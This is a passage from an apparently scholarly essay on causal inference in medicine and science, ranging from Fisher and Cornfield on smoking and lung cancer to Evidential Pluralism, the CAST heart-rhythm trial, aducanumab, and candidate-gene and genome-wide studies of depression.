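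Fisher's best argument from the data was about inhaling. If smoke causes cancer by touching the airways, people who inhale should be at greater risk. Yet Doll and Hill's lung-cancer patients were no more likely to inhale than the other patients. Heavy smokers inhaled more often than light smokers, which made the result even odder. Fisher accused Doll and Hill of dismissing it, but in 1950 they had written that it was more reasonable to accept the finding and wait for further research. Fisher was right to test a prediction of the supposed mechanism, but later studies found that risk did increase with inhaling.

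Fisher also pointed out that smoking had increased far more among women than among men, while lung cancer was rising faster among men. The delay between smoking and cancer explains this. Most women old enough to get lung cancer in the 1950s had never smoked or had started late. Lung cancer deaths among women rose steeply in later decades.

### Cornfield's inequality

The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered the genetic explanation in their 1959 paper *Smoking and lung cancer*. They argued that the excess risk among smokers was too large for an indirect association to explain, and asked how common the confounder would have to be if smoking itself had no effect.

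Suppose that some people have a constitution X, which raises the risk of lung cancer, and that smoking has no effect. Let

- p₁ be the share of smokers who have X,
- p₀ be the share of non-smokers who have X,
- b be the risk of lung cancer without X,
- r be the number of times X multiplies that risk.

Among smokers, a share p₁ has the risk br and the rest have the risk b. Their average risk is

p₁br + (1 − p₁)b = b[1 + p₁(r − 1)]

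In the same way, the average risk among non-smokers is b[1 + p₀(r − 1)]. Dividing one by the other gives the relative risk R that researchers would observe:

R = [1 + p₁(r − 1)] / [1 + p₀(r − 1)]

The baseline risk b has cancelled out. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

R + Rp₀(r − 1) = 1 + p₁(r − 1)

Moving the 1 to the left and dividing by p₀(r − 1) gives

p₁/p₀ = R + (R − 1) / [p₀(r − 1)]

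If smokers have the higher risk, R is greater than 1 and the last term is positive, so p₁/p₀ is greater than R. If smokers have nine times the risk, X must be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The ratio is close to nine only when X raises the risk so much that almost nobody gets lung cancer without it.

The table shows what a ninefold risk requires if 5 per cent of non-smokers have X.

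| X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by | Share of smokers who must have X |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | Impossible (134 per cent) |
| 20 | 87 per cent |
| 100 | 53 per cent |
| No limit: nobody gets lung cancer without X | 45 per cent |

At most 100 per cent of smokers can have X, so at most 11 per cent of non-smokers can have it. X must also multiply the risk by more than nine. An ordinary confounder would produce a much smaller difference in risk. For example, if X doubled the risk, and 80 per cent of smokers but only 20 per cent of non-smokers had it, smokers would have 1.8/1.2 = 1.5 times the risk of non-smokers.

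The heaviest smokers among the British doctors had a relative risk of 166/7, or about 24. X would have to be at least 24 times as common among these smokers as among non-smokers, at least 12 times as common among moderate smokers, and at least 7 times as common among light smokers. If several factors act together, at least one combination of them would have to be this much more common.

The inequality means that anyone who proposes a confounder is also making a claim about its size, though it does not rule out such a constitution. Anyone who preferred the genetic explanation had to believe in an undiscovered trait that had an enormous effect on cancer and was more common among heavier smokers. They also had to explain the fifteenfold rise in recorded deaths over 25 years some other way, because a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher suggested better diagnosis and the growth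 of cities.

Joseph Berkson, an American statistician, raised an objection that the inequality doesn't address. He pointed out that smokers also had higher death rates from many diseases with no obvious connection to one another, and suspected that the studies were biased by who joined them and how researchers recorded causes of death. To explain the link with lung cancer, such biases would have had to produce roughly the same large excess of deaths among smokers in studies of British doctors, American volunteers and insured veterans.

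Geneticists have since found that Fisher was partly right. Common variants of a nicotine receptor gene make people smoke more, and each copy is associated with a roughly 30 per cent higher risk of lung cancer, probably largely because of the extra smoking. This effect is much too weak to produce a ninefold difference. A large Nordic study published in 2017 tested the role of genes more directly by comparing identical twins of whom only one had ever smoked. The smoker was about five times as likely to develop lung cancer, even though both had the same genes.

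### What scientists knew about the mechanism

By 1959 scientists had evidence for several steps by which smoke might cause cancer. Tobacco smoke contains benzpyrene (now usually called benzo[a]pyrene), which is also found in the soot that gave chimney sweeps scrotal cancer. The physician Ernst Wynder had produced tumours in laboratory animals by painting cigarette tar on their skin over long periods, and other laboratories had repeated the result.

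Burney described how the tar might act in the lungs. Tiny hairs called cilia line the airways and carry mucus, with any dirt in it, up towards the throat. The mucus slows down where the cilia are missing or damaged. An experimenter who put ink and smoke into the airways of freshly killed calves saw particles collect at such places. Tar that collected there would stay in contact with the cells underneath. Other researchers examined about 25,000 sections of tissue taken at autopsy from 117 people and found more abnormal cells in those who had smoked more.

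Nobody had shown the whole process from smoke to tumour. One researcher had exposed mice, rats and hamsters to strong cigarette smoke for five years without producing a lung tumour. Burney thought such experiments inconclusive. Small animals live for only a few years, while lung cancer in people usually takes decades to develop, so the negative result was only weak evidence against a causal link. Burney judged that the evidence implicated smoking as the principal cause of the increase in lung cancer.

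In 1964, a committee appointed by the next Surgeon General concluded more firmly that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006) reconstructed its reasoning in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The ten members had taken no public position on smoking, and the tobacco industry's institute had been allowed to remove names from the list of candidates. The committee had 24 case-control studies and 7 cohort studies, and across the cohort studies smokers had 10.8 times the death rate from lung cancer of non-smokers. It reached its conclusion even though ten attempts to produce tumours by putting tar in animals' lungs or windpipes had given negative or unclear results.

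Parascandola and colleagues compared six verdicts on four kinds of cancer in the reports of 1964 and 1982. A lack of animal evidence never prevented a causal verdict. Studies of abnormal cells in smokers were available in all three cases where the committees inferred a cause, and in none of the other three. The same three cases also had the strongest associations, with odds ratios above 3, and six verdicts are too few to tell whether the evidence about mechanisms or the strength of the association was decisive. Neither report concluded that smoking causes bladder cancer, although 16 of 18 studies were positive by 1982. Scientists have since accepted that it does.

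Much better evidence about the mechanism came in the 1990s. The body converts benzo[a]pyrene into a reactive form that attaches to guanine, one of the four chemical letters of DNA. When the cell copies the damaged DNA, it may replace the guanine with the wrong letter. In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko, Gerd Pfeifer and colleagues treated human cells with the reactive chemical and found that it attached to p53, a gene that helps prevent tumours, most strongly at places where lung tumours often have mutations. Geneticists later found a characteristic pattern of mutations throughout the DNA of smokers' lung tumours, similar to the pattern that benzo[a]pyrene produces in the laboratory.

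The chemical's marks in smokers' tumours were a different kind of evidence from what another cohort study would have provided. If people's constitution caused both their smoking and their cancer, there would be no reason to expect those marks.

### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

In his 1965 lecture, *The environment and disease*, Hill set out nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The table applies them to smoking.

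| Viewpoint | What to ask | Smoking and lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | How large is the association? | About tenfold |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places? | All 24 case-control and 7 cohort studies reviewed in 1964 were positive |
| Specificity | Is it limited to certain people or diseases? | Partly: much stronger for lung cancer than for most other diseases |
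| Temporality | Does the cause come first? | People usually smoke for decades before they fall ill |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | 7, 47, 86 and 166 deaths per 100,000 as smoking increases |
| Plausibility | Does current biology suggest how it could happen? | Smoke reaches the lungs and contains known carcinogens |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else is known about the disease? | Lung cancer rose after cigarettes became popular |
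| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | People who stopped had lower risk, though nobody assigned them to stop |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Soot causes cancer in chimney sweeps |

Hill thought that none of his nine viewpoints could settle the question alone and that none was indispensable. A plausible mechanism was helpful, but he was convinced that scientists could not demand one. He recalled a 19th-century essayist who had mocked the idea that passengers on emigrant ships caught typhus from vermin, at a time when nobody knew that lice spread the disease.

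Coherence is a weaker condition than plausibility. It requires only that a causal claim not seriously conflict with established facts about the disease. The distinction resembles that between an unknown mechanism and one that has been ruled out. Hill thought laboratory work could greatly strengthen a causal claim and even identify the harmful substance, but that its absence could not invalidate what researchers had observed in people. Arsenic, for example, caused skin cancer in humans, although nobody had managed to produce the cancer in animals.

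### Evidential Pluralism

Evidential Pluralism grew out of a 2007 claim by Russo and Williamson that other philosophers named the Russo–Williamson thesis. Shan and Williamson (2025), in *Precis of Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, divide the view into two claims. Under object pluralism, researchers must normally establish both a correlation and a mechanism. Under study pluralism, they should consider both association studies and mechanistic studies, where available, when assessing a causal claim.

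Jones and colleagues add that the mechanism must account for the size of the correlation. For example, a mechanism that could only double the risk of lung cancer would not explain a tenfold difference. The explanation must also include other processes that strengthen or counteract the effect.

Supporters of the view do not insist on knowing the mechanism's details. Several of them, including Williamson, wrote in 2014 that a well-conducted randomised trial can in principle establish a causal claim by itself if it makes other explanations of the correlation implausible enough. The cohort studies of smoking, together with Cornfield's inequality, could do the same without random assignment.

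Stegenga (2022), in *Evidence of effectiveness*, points out that if statistics alone can provide evidence of a mechanism, then in practice the thesis requires much the same evidence as its opponents do. Stegenga therefore counts as mechanistic evidence only information about the causal chain itself, such as the effect of tar on cells. On that reading, the thesis implies that Doll and Hill, who had no such evidence, could not have established a cause in 1950, however many patients they had interviewed.

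### Causes inside a black box

Richard Doll and the epidemiologist Richard Peto argued in 1981 that careful studies of populations could identify many environmental causes of cancer. This approach lets researchers treat a disease as a "black box" whose contents they do not need to know. Broadbent defends much of this approach in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, and calls the discovery of mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method".

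People can know that A causes B without knowing how. Turkish drinkers knew for centuries that water turns the spirit raki cloudy before chemists explained why. A demand that every causal claim be backed by a mechanism could never be met, because each step in a mechanism is another causal claim that would need a mechanism of its own.

Broadbent also thinks the demand for a mechanism favours familiar mechanisms over unfamiliar ones. Doctors knew that stomach acid contributes to ulcers by damaging the stomach's lining, but this knowledge did not lead them to the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes many ulcers and which antibiotics can kill. Many doctors doubted that bacteria could survive in so much acid. So even a correct mechanism can distract from the cause that would be most useful to know.

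Broadbent interprets the claim that smoking causes lung cancer as a claim that some mechanism connects them, so he agrees with Evidential Pluralism that a mechanism must exist. He also accepts that knowing the mechanism makes it safer to generalise to other people. He disagrees with supporters of Evidential Pluralism about whether researchers normally have to study the mechanism before they can be confident of the cause.

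Early studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women against heart disease, and doctors acted on this before later research found the opposite. Women on the treatment had roughly half the risk of other women in those early studies. By Cornfield's inequality, a harmful factor only a little more than twice as common among untreated women could have produced that difference, and differences in wealth and general health can be that large. Association studies are therefore much easier to trust when they show a ninefold risk than a twofold one.

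### When either kind of evidence is enough

Stegenga uses Bayes' rule to explain why both sides have convincing examples. Strong data can settle whether a causal claim is true if its prior probability is neither very high nor very low. If the prior is extreme, ordinary data make little difference. For example, physics already makes it nearly certain that parachutes save lives, so no trial is needed to show it.

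Bias weakens the data because it gives them another possible explanation. Suppose a drug has a 30 per cent chance of working before a trial, and there is also a 30 per cent chance that the drug is useless but the trial has a bias that could imitate a benefit. Suppose either would produce a positive result 90 per cent of the time, and that without them one would occur 5 per cent of the time. After a positive result, the probability that the drug works is

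(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 48 per cent

If a better design reduces the chance of such a bias to 3 per cent, the answer is 82 per cent. Independent evidence about the mechanism matters more when bias is hard to exclude.

Stegenga endorses a modest version of the demand for mechanisms, because even someone who relies on statistics has to judge whether the prior probability is extreme, and that takes some knowledge of how things work. This is right, but it can take very little knowledge. In 1950 it was enough to know that smoke enters the lungs and that no established theory implied it was harmless.

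Other philosophers think either kind of evidence can be enough by itself. François Claveau argues that mechanistic evidence alone can establish causes in the social sciences. Broadbent gives the example of oxygen, which we know is among the causes of every car crash because engines and drivers need it. Nobody has to compare crashes with and without oxygen to know this.

IARC's classifications fit this view better than Stegenga suggests when he places the agency on the side of mechanisms. Its highest category, Group 1, contains agents that cause cancer in humans. An agent can qualify through studies of people alone, if experts can exclude chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It can also qualify through strong evidence about the mechanism combined with animal experiments. Benzo[a]pyrene qualified by the second route because people encounter it only in mixtures such as soot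 and smoke, so researchers cannot study its effect on them separately. IARC recognised tobacco smoke as a carcinogen in 1986, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*.

### Which side smoking supports

The history of smoking does not settle whether statistics alone can establish a cause, because the evidence from tar and damaged cells appeared at about the same time as the cohort studies. The official committees had both when they reached their conclusions. Doll and Hill drew their conclusion in 1950 without evidence of a mechanism, but they had only case-control studies then, and Fisher reports that Hill was unwilling in private to say that causation had been proved.

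Without the laboratory work, the evidence in 1959 would still have included a tenfold difference in several large groups and a risk that rose with each level of smoking and fell after people stopped. The rival explanation would still have needed an undiscovered trait of extraordinary strength. That was enough to justify the causal claim. The black-box stance is right here, and a version of Evidential Pluralism that always required direct evidence about the causal chain would be wrong. The case is compatible with a version that asks only for good reason to think a mechanism exists. It is also compatible with the qualifier "normally", since few associations are this strong.

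### Social science and the charge of bias

Weaker associations are common in social science, where randomised experiments are often impossible. Shan and Williamson apply Evidential Pluralism to sociology, economics, political science and law. One of their examples is the claim that legalising abortion in the United States in the 1970s reduced crime in the 1990s. Many other things changed in those two decades, so comparing crime rates before and after gives little evidence about the cause. Evidence about the steps between legalisation and the fall in crime, such as whether fewer children grew up in circumstances that make crime more likely, could help to distinguish the effect of legalisation from the effects of other changes.

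Critics reply that mechanisms are too easy to invent and that judging them gives people more room to reach the answer they want. A rule such as "approve a drug after two positive trials" is harder to manipulate than a general judgement about all the evidence. Some critics also fear that drug companies would benefit. US regulators gave the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab accelerated approval largely on mechanistic evidence that some researchers considered weak, and its maker later abandoned the drug.

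Jones and colleagues answer that mechanistic studies can be randomised trials, observational studies or interviews, so they are not a single, inferior type of study. Reviewers can check each for bias in the usual ways. Including every relevant study also leaves less room to select convenient ones. Association studies and mechanistic studies tend to have different biases, so an error in one is less likely to recur in the other. Requiring both also raises the standard for declaring that a treatment works.

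The last reply is persuasive for aducanumab, because Evidential Pluralism would also have required good evidence that patients improved. But a higher standard of evidence also helps anyone who benefits from delay. In 1957 Clarence Little, speaking for the tobacco industry's research committee, questioned whether there was enough evidence to call smoking a cause. He cited the many experiments in which animals had inhaled smoke without developing the usual human type of lung cancer. A cigarette company may want the lack of evidence about a mechanism to count against all other evidence, even though the maker of a new drug may want weak evidence of this kind to count in its favour.

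Smokers could decide whether to quit before this argument was settled. Fisher objected to publicity campaigns that frightened people before scientists had proved the danger, but he thought it perfectly rational for someone who did not care much about smoking to give it up as insurance.

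## Heart-rhythm drugs and depression genes: plausible mechanisms that misled

The better researchers are at judging mechanisms, the more a missing mechanism should count against a causal claim. Suppose they can name a plausible mechanism for 90 per cent of true causal claims but for only 10 per cent of false ones. Having a mechanism then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9, and lacking one divides them by 9. If the figures are 60 and 50 per cent, having a mechanism raises the odds by only a fifth, and lacking one lowers them by a fifth. In medicine and genetics, some claims with mechanisms that experts found convincing were later tested on a large scale.

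### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which one of the heart's lower chambers contracts too early. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, often from fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that pumps no blood. In the 1980s two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, proved very good at suppressing extra beats, and doctors inferred that they would also prevent sudden deaths. By 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking them, according to the manufacturers' estimate quoted in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

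The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to test the inference. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. After confirming that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, the investigators randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. The comparison therefore included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, as their makers intended.

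In April 1989 the board monitoring the trial found so many deaths among patients on the two drugs that the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final death count covers an average of ten months per patient. Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
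| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3 per cent) | 26 (3.5 per cent) |

There was about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. If all 200,000 users had faced the same extra risk, nearly 10,000 would have died from it within ten months. The real number was probably lower, because many users had milder conditions. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) cites an estimate that heart-rhythm drugs in general killed more people every year than died in action in the Vietnam War. If the comparison is with the roughly 47,000 Americans killed in action, that many deaths a year would require about 800,000 users at the trial's level of risk.

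When the investigators published the full results in 1991, they wrote that the mechanisms behind the extra deaths were unknown. Regulators and manufacturers had already warned doctors against giving the drugs to such patients. The difference in deaths between the two randomised groups had overturned a claim that came with a detailed explanation, even though the cause of that difference was unknown.

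### Where the reasoning failed

There was good evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats. The weakest step in the supposed mechanism was the claim that extra beats cause fibrillation, which rested mainly on the fact that patients with more extra beats died more often. People had taken this correlation for a cause, but scarring of the heart was a possible confounder because it can produce both extra beats and fibrillation. In that case, suppressing the beats might not prevent fibrillation.

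This could explain why the drugs did not help, but not why they killed people. They probably did so by slowing the electrical signal that makes heart muscle contract. In damaged muscle, a slowed signal can travel in a circle and keep setting off new contractions. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) attributes the deaths to scars and to muscle that was still short of blood. Doctors knew that the drugs could make some patients' rhythm worse, although Maloney notes that advertisements had played this down. Beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, did improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats.

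Howick treats the case as a warning against relying on mechanisms. Parkkinen and colleagues think people paid too little attention to the evidence about the mechanism, which gave little reason to expect that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The philosopher Bennett Holman blames the drug companies. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarizes his account of a conference where experts, companies and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed what a trial of such a drug should measure. The cardiologist who led the conference had company funding and cut short criticism of the idea that suppressing extra beats was enough. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed.

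These explanations are compatible. Experts could see the weak step at the time, as Parkkinen and colleagues suggest. But hundreds of thousands of patients took the drugs anyway. A way of judging evidence has to work for the people who use it, including those a company is trying to persuade.

### Howick's critique and the ranking of evidence

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s, ranks types of study by how likely they are to mislead. Reviews of many randomised trials usually come first, followed by single trials, cohort studies and case-control studies. Reasoning from mechanisms comes near the bottom, and Howick points out that one influential 2008 ranking leaves it out.

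He gives general reasons for caution. Knowledge of the body's mechanisms is incomplete. A chart of human metabolism, which is only part of what determines a swallowed drug's effects, has 49 explanatory notes, some of them marking steps whose workings are unknown. Small doubts also add up. If each of an argument's four steps has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has a 66 per cent chance. Even if every step is right, the drug may have another effect that cancels the benefit.

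The other reason is that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat. The same drug may activate different mechanisms in different patients, or have opposite effects on the same one.

Howick accepts some arguments from mechanism. A large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, so he thinks doctors could have concluded without a trial that it would help patients breathe. Researchers ran the trial anyway and found that it did. The argument was reliable because it had few steps, earlier studies had tested the uncertain ones, and the last step was simply that air flows more easily through a wider tube.

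*The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* (2020) sets similar standards for reasoning about drugs. Ideally, researchers should show each part of a mechanism at work in several tissues and species. They should also show that strengthening or blocking it changes the outcome, at doses that could occur in a living body. Few of the mechanisms people cite in everyday arguments would meet these standards.

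### Using both kinds of study

The philosopher Miriam Solomon goes further than Howick and argues that mechanisms can suggest treatments to test but provide no evidence that those treatments work. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde (2019), in *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, reply that this applies at most to mechanisms considered alone. They borrow a comparison with reinforced concrete, in which concrete resists compression and steel resists stretching. Similarly, a trial shows the net effect of everything a drug does, including effects nobody thought of, while evidence about the mechanism makes it less likely that something other than the drug caused the trial's result.

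Their example is interferon for hepatitis C. The body clears the standard drug so quickly that patients on three doses a week had two days with too little of it to stop the virus multiplying. Attaching a large molecule to the drug keeps it in the body longer. Randomised trials then found that the altered drug cleared the virus in more patients, as the mechanism implied.

The combination can still fail if both kinds of evidence are wrong. The early studies that misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy also had a mechanism to support them, since the therapy improves blood fats. A large randomised trial then pointed to harm, at least for women over 60. According to Howick, researchers had noticed in the earlier data that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones can't plausibly prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

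Jones and colleagues defend the use of both kinds of evidence with a review of mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. An influential review of 18 randomised trials had found that masks made little or no difference to the spread of infection, but most of the trials predated the pandemic and tested whether masks protect the wearer, not other people. Jones and colleagues added other evidence, including an American study linking local mandates to a threefold increase in mask wearing and laboratory work showing that the virus can stay infectious in the air for hours. They concluded that mandates reduce infections. The evidence makes some benefit likely, but the mechanism doesn't show how large it is, and many of the observational studies had a critical risk of bias.

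### Aducanumab

In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease on an argument much like the one about extra heartbeats. The drug is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, had run two identically designed trials with nearly 3,300 patients and stopped both early because an interim analysis suggested the drug would fail. When Biogen then analysed a fuller set of data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high dose had not helped.

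The FDA's outside advisers accepted that the drug removed plaques, but were not persuaded that this helped patients, and none recommended approval. The FDA approved it anyway under its accelerated programme. This allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a measurement, such as the amount of plaque, that regulators consider reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients (a surrogate endpoint). The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

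Sung and Holman (2023), in *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, argue that Evidential Pluralism supports the approval because, on that view, the evidence that the drug removed plaques made up for weak trials. They expected that the drug would eventually have to be withdrawn, and challenged supporters of the view to predict the outcomes of such cases in advance. Andreoletti and Pérez-González (2024), in *The reliability of evidential pluralism in drug regulation*, reply that the view would have recommended rejection, because it requires evidence for the whole mechanism and Biogen had none for the step from fewer plaques to slower decline.

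That is the better reading of Evidential Pluralism, but Andreoletti and Pérez-González go too far when they say no evidence supports this step. Rare mutations that alter the production of amyloid cause Alzheimer's disease unusually early in life. In a trial of 1,795 patients reported in 2022, lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, slowed decline by 27 per cent. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, citing its business priorities, so the withdrawal does not show who was right.

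Between December 1992 and December 2021 the FDA approved 278 drugs through the accelerated programme. It later gave 139 of them ordinary approval and withdrew 32, while the others were still awaiting a decision. Andreoletti and Pérez-González compare this withdrawal rate, 11 per cent, with 2.8 per cent for drugs approved between 1980 and 1992, and tentatively conclude that relying on mechanisms leads to worse decisions. But the FDA normally withdraws a drug with ordinary approval only if it proves unsafe. It does not require another trial of whether the drug works, so it would rarely discover that such a drug was useless.

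Of the drugs with accelerated approval whose cases the FDA had decided, 81 per cent went on to ordinary approval, which is a more informative figure. One of them was crizotinib, which blocks a protein that drives the growth of certain lung tumours. Regulators seem to judge mechanisms correctly fairly often when they have examined each step and the drug has already shown some effect in patients. The figure may overstate how often they are right, because some confirmatory trials measured another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grew again.

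### Choosing depression genes by their biology

Depression runs in families, and twin studies suggest that genes are part of the reason. Before geneticists could cheaply test the whole genome, they picked "candidate genes" whose biology seemed relevant. The best known is the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Common antidepressants such as fluoxetine block this protein. The gene comes in a long version and a short one, which lacks 44 letters of DNA and leads cells to make less of the transporter.

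In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported on 847 young New Zealanders. Among those who had experienced at least four stressful events, 33 per cent of people with a short copy had become depressed, compared with 17 per cent of people with two long copies. A brain-scanning study of 28 people had already found that those with a short copy reacted more strongly to frightened or angry faces in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Researchers now had an account of how a gene could lead to depression by affecting a protein and, through it, the amygdala.

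If blocking the transporter relieves depression, one might expect people who make less of it to have some protection. Researchers suggested that a shortage early in life could instead change how the brain develops in ways that raise the risk. That is possible, but a mechanism that could have explained either result gives little support to the one they found.

By 2013, a literature search returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic associations with depression, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) lists 26 genes for which researchers had pooled the available studies. Seven showed a significant association, while chance alone would produce about one. For the serotonin transporter gene, an analysis of 39 studies gave an odds ratio of 1.09, a much smaller effect than early reports had suggested. Another, of 14 studies, gave 1.05, which could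 easily be due to chance.

Pooling does not help much if researchers publish mainly their positive results. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed a decade of psychiatric studies that, like Caspi's, combined a candidate gene with an environmental influence. Of the studies that tested a new combination, 96 per cent reported a positive result, but only 27 per cent of replication attempts succeeded. The failed replications tended to have larger samples than the successful ones.

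Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 genes most often studied for depression. They fixed their analysis in advance and used samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people, hundreds of times larger than many of the original samples. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood trauma. As a group, the candidate genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

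Defenders of candidate genes objected that large studies measure depression and stress crudely. Border and colleagues calculated that errors in diagnosing depression were unlikely to explain their results. In 2018, another team pooled data on 38,802 people, following a plan it had published beforehand, and found no strong interaction between stress and the serotonin transporter gene.

The comparison with other genes is unusually direct evidence about how well experts judge mechanisms. If they had judged well, the genes they chose should have done better than the ones they passed over. For depression, biological plausibility seems to have left the odds about the same. Candidate genes for cognitive ability failed in much the same way. The approach did better for type 2 diabetes, where genome-wide scans confirmed a few candidates, including two genes for proteins that diabetes drugs act on.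 Physiologists know far more about how the body controls blood sugar than anyone knows about how the brain produces a mood.

### Scans that start without a mechanism

In a genome-wide scan, researchers compare people with and without a condition at millions of places where DNA commonly varies, without favouring any gene. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the scan amounts to about a million independent tests. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, a million tests would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Geneticists therefore divide the threshold by the number of tests:

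0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>

If no variant had any effect, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole scan would be

1 − (1 − 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 4.9 per cent

Such a strict threshold can make up for low prior odds. Suppose one variant in a thousand affects the risk of depression, and a small study has a 20 per cent chance of detecting such a variant. A positive result at the 5 per cent threshold has a Bayes factor of 0.20/0.05, or 4, so the odds are still only about 1 to 250. Now suppose a scan is large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the variant. A result that passes the strict threshold has a Bayes factor of

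0.80 / (5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>) = 16 million

which raises the odds to about 16,000 to 1. Researchers who relied on small studies needed the biology to raise the prior odds a great deal, and it did not. Researchers with a large scan don't need it to.

But scans require enormous samples. In 2013 a scan with 9,240 depressed patients found no variant that passed the threshold. In 2019 researchers found 102 variants in data on about 800,000 people, then tested them in a separate group of 1.3 million, where 87 were significant again after correction for the number of tests. In 2025 an international consortium compared 688,808 people who had depression with more than 4 million who did not and identified 697 variants.

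Each variant has a very small effect, typically changing the odds of depression by a few per cent. Scores that add up the effects of variants across the genome explained at most about 6 per cent of the differences in risk. One old candidate, the gene for a dopamine receptor, lies near one of the variants, but with hundreds of variants spread over the genome, some candidates were bound to lie near one. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) concludes that it is unlikely, though not impossible, that any single common variant has a large and reliable influence on how something like exercise affects depression.

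### When everything correlates with everything

Ruling out chance does not show which theory is right, as the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued for decades. In 1966 he and David Lykken used questionnaires from 57,000 Minnesota school pupils to test every pair of 15 characteristics, such as sex, religion and number of siblings, for an association. All 105 pairs were statistically significantly associated, and for 96 per cent of them, chance alone would produce so strong an association less than once in a million times. Meehl called this background of slight correlations the "crud factor". He thought the associations were real, because people's families, abilities, beliefs and circumstances influence one another in many ways.

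Whether such an association counts as significant depends mainly on sample size. With a correlation of 0.03, one variable accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation in the other. That correlation is only 0.6 standard errors from zero in a sample of 400 people, too few to distinguish it from chance, but 7 standard errors from zero in a sample of 57,000.

If almost all traits are slightly correlated, a very large sample will show a significant correlation between almost any two. A false theory that predicts the direction of the correlation then has about an even chance of being right, so a successful prediction has a Bayes factor of at most about 2. General relativity faced a much harder test because it had to predict that Mercury's orbit would shift by an extra 43 arcseconds a century, not just by some extra amount in the right direction. A psychological theory gains more support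 if it correctly predicts how strong a correlation should be, or where it should disappear.

Random assignment removes Meehl's problem for causal claims, so researchers could conclude from the deaths in the heart-rhythm trial that the drugs were dangerous before anyone knew how they killed. Strict statistical methods can take the place of a mechanism here. A suitable significance threshold and replication guard against chance findings, a plan fixed in advance guards against selective analysis, and randomisation guards against confounding.

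A genome-wide scan has no random assignment. Depression cannot change the genes a person was born with, which excludes reverse causation, but confounding is still possible. For example, a scan for chopstick use in a mixed population would find many variants that are more common in East Asia, none of which affects how people eat. Geneticists adjust for ancestry and can also compare siblings, who receive their parents' variants at random. A 2022 study of 178,086 siblings found that genetic associations with depressive symptoms were weaker within families than in the general population. Part of the association in the general population therefore probably reflects family background or ancestry, even if its p-value is very small.

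Even a variant that does affect depression may act through any of several nearby genes, and the scan can't show which gene or what it does. Researchers would need to know both to design a drug, and finding out requires laboratory work.

Statistics from one group of patients also do not show whether the result holds for other groups. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have applied the heart-rhythm trial too widely, avoiding flecainide in people with kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover. If the drug is dangerous only when heart muscle is scarred or short of blood, some of these people could take it safely. To find out, doctors need another trial or a better understanding of how the drug killed patients.

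## Precognition and faster-than-light neutrinos: results that contradicted physics

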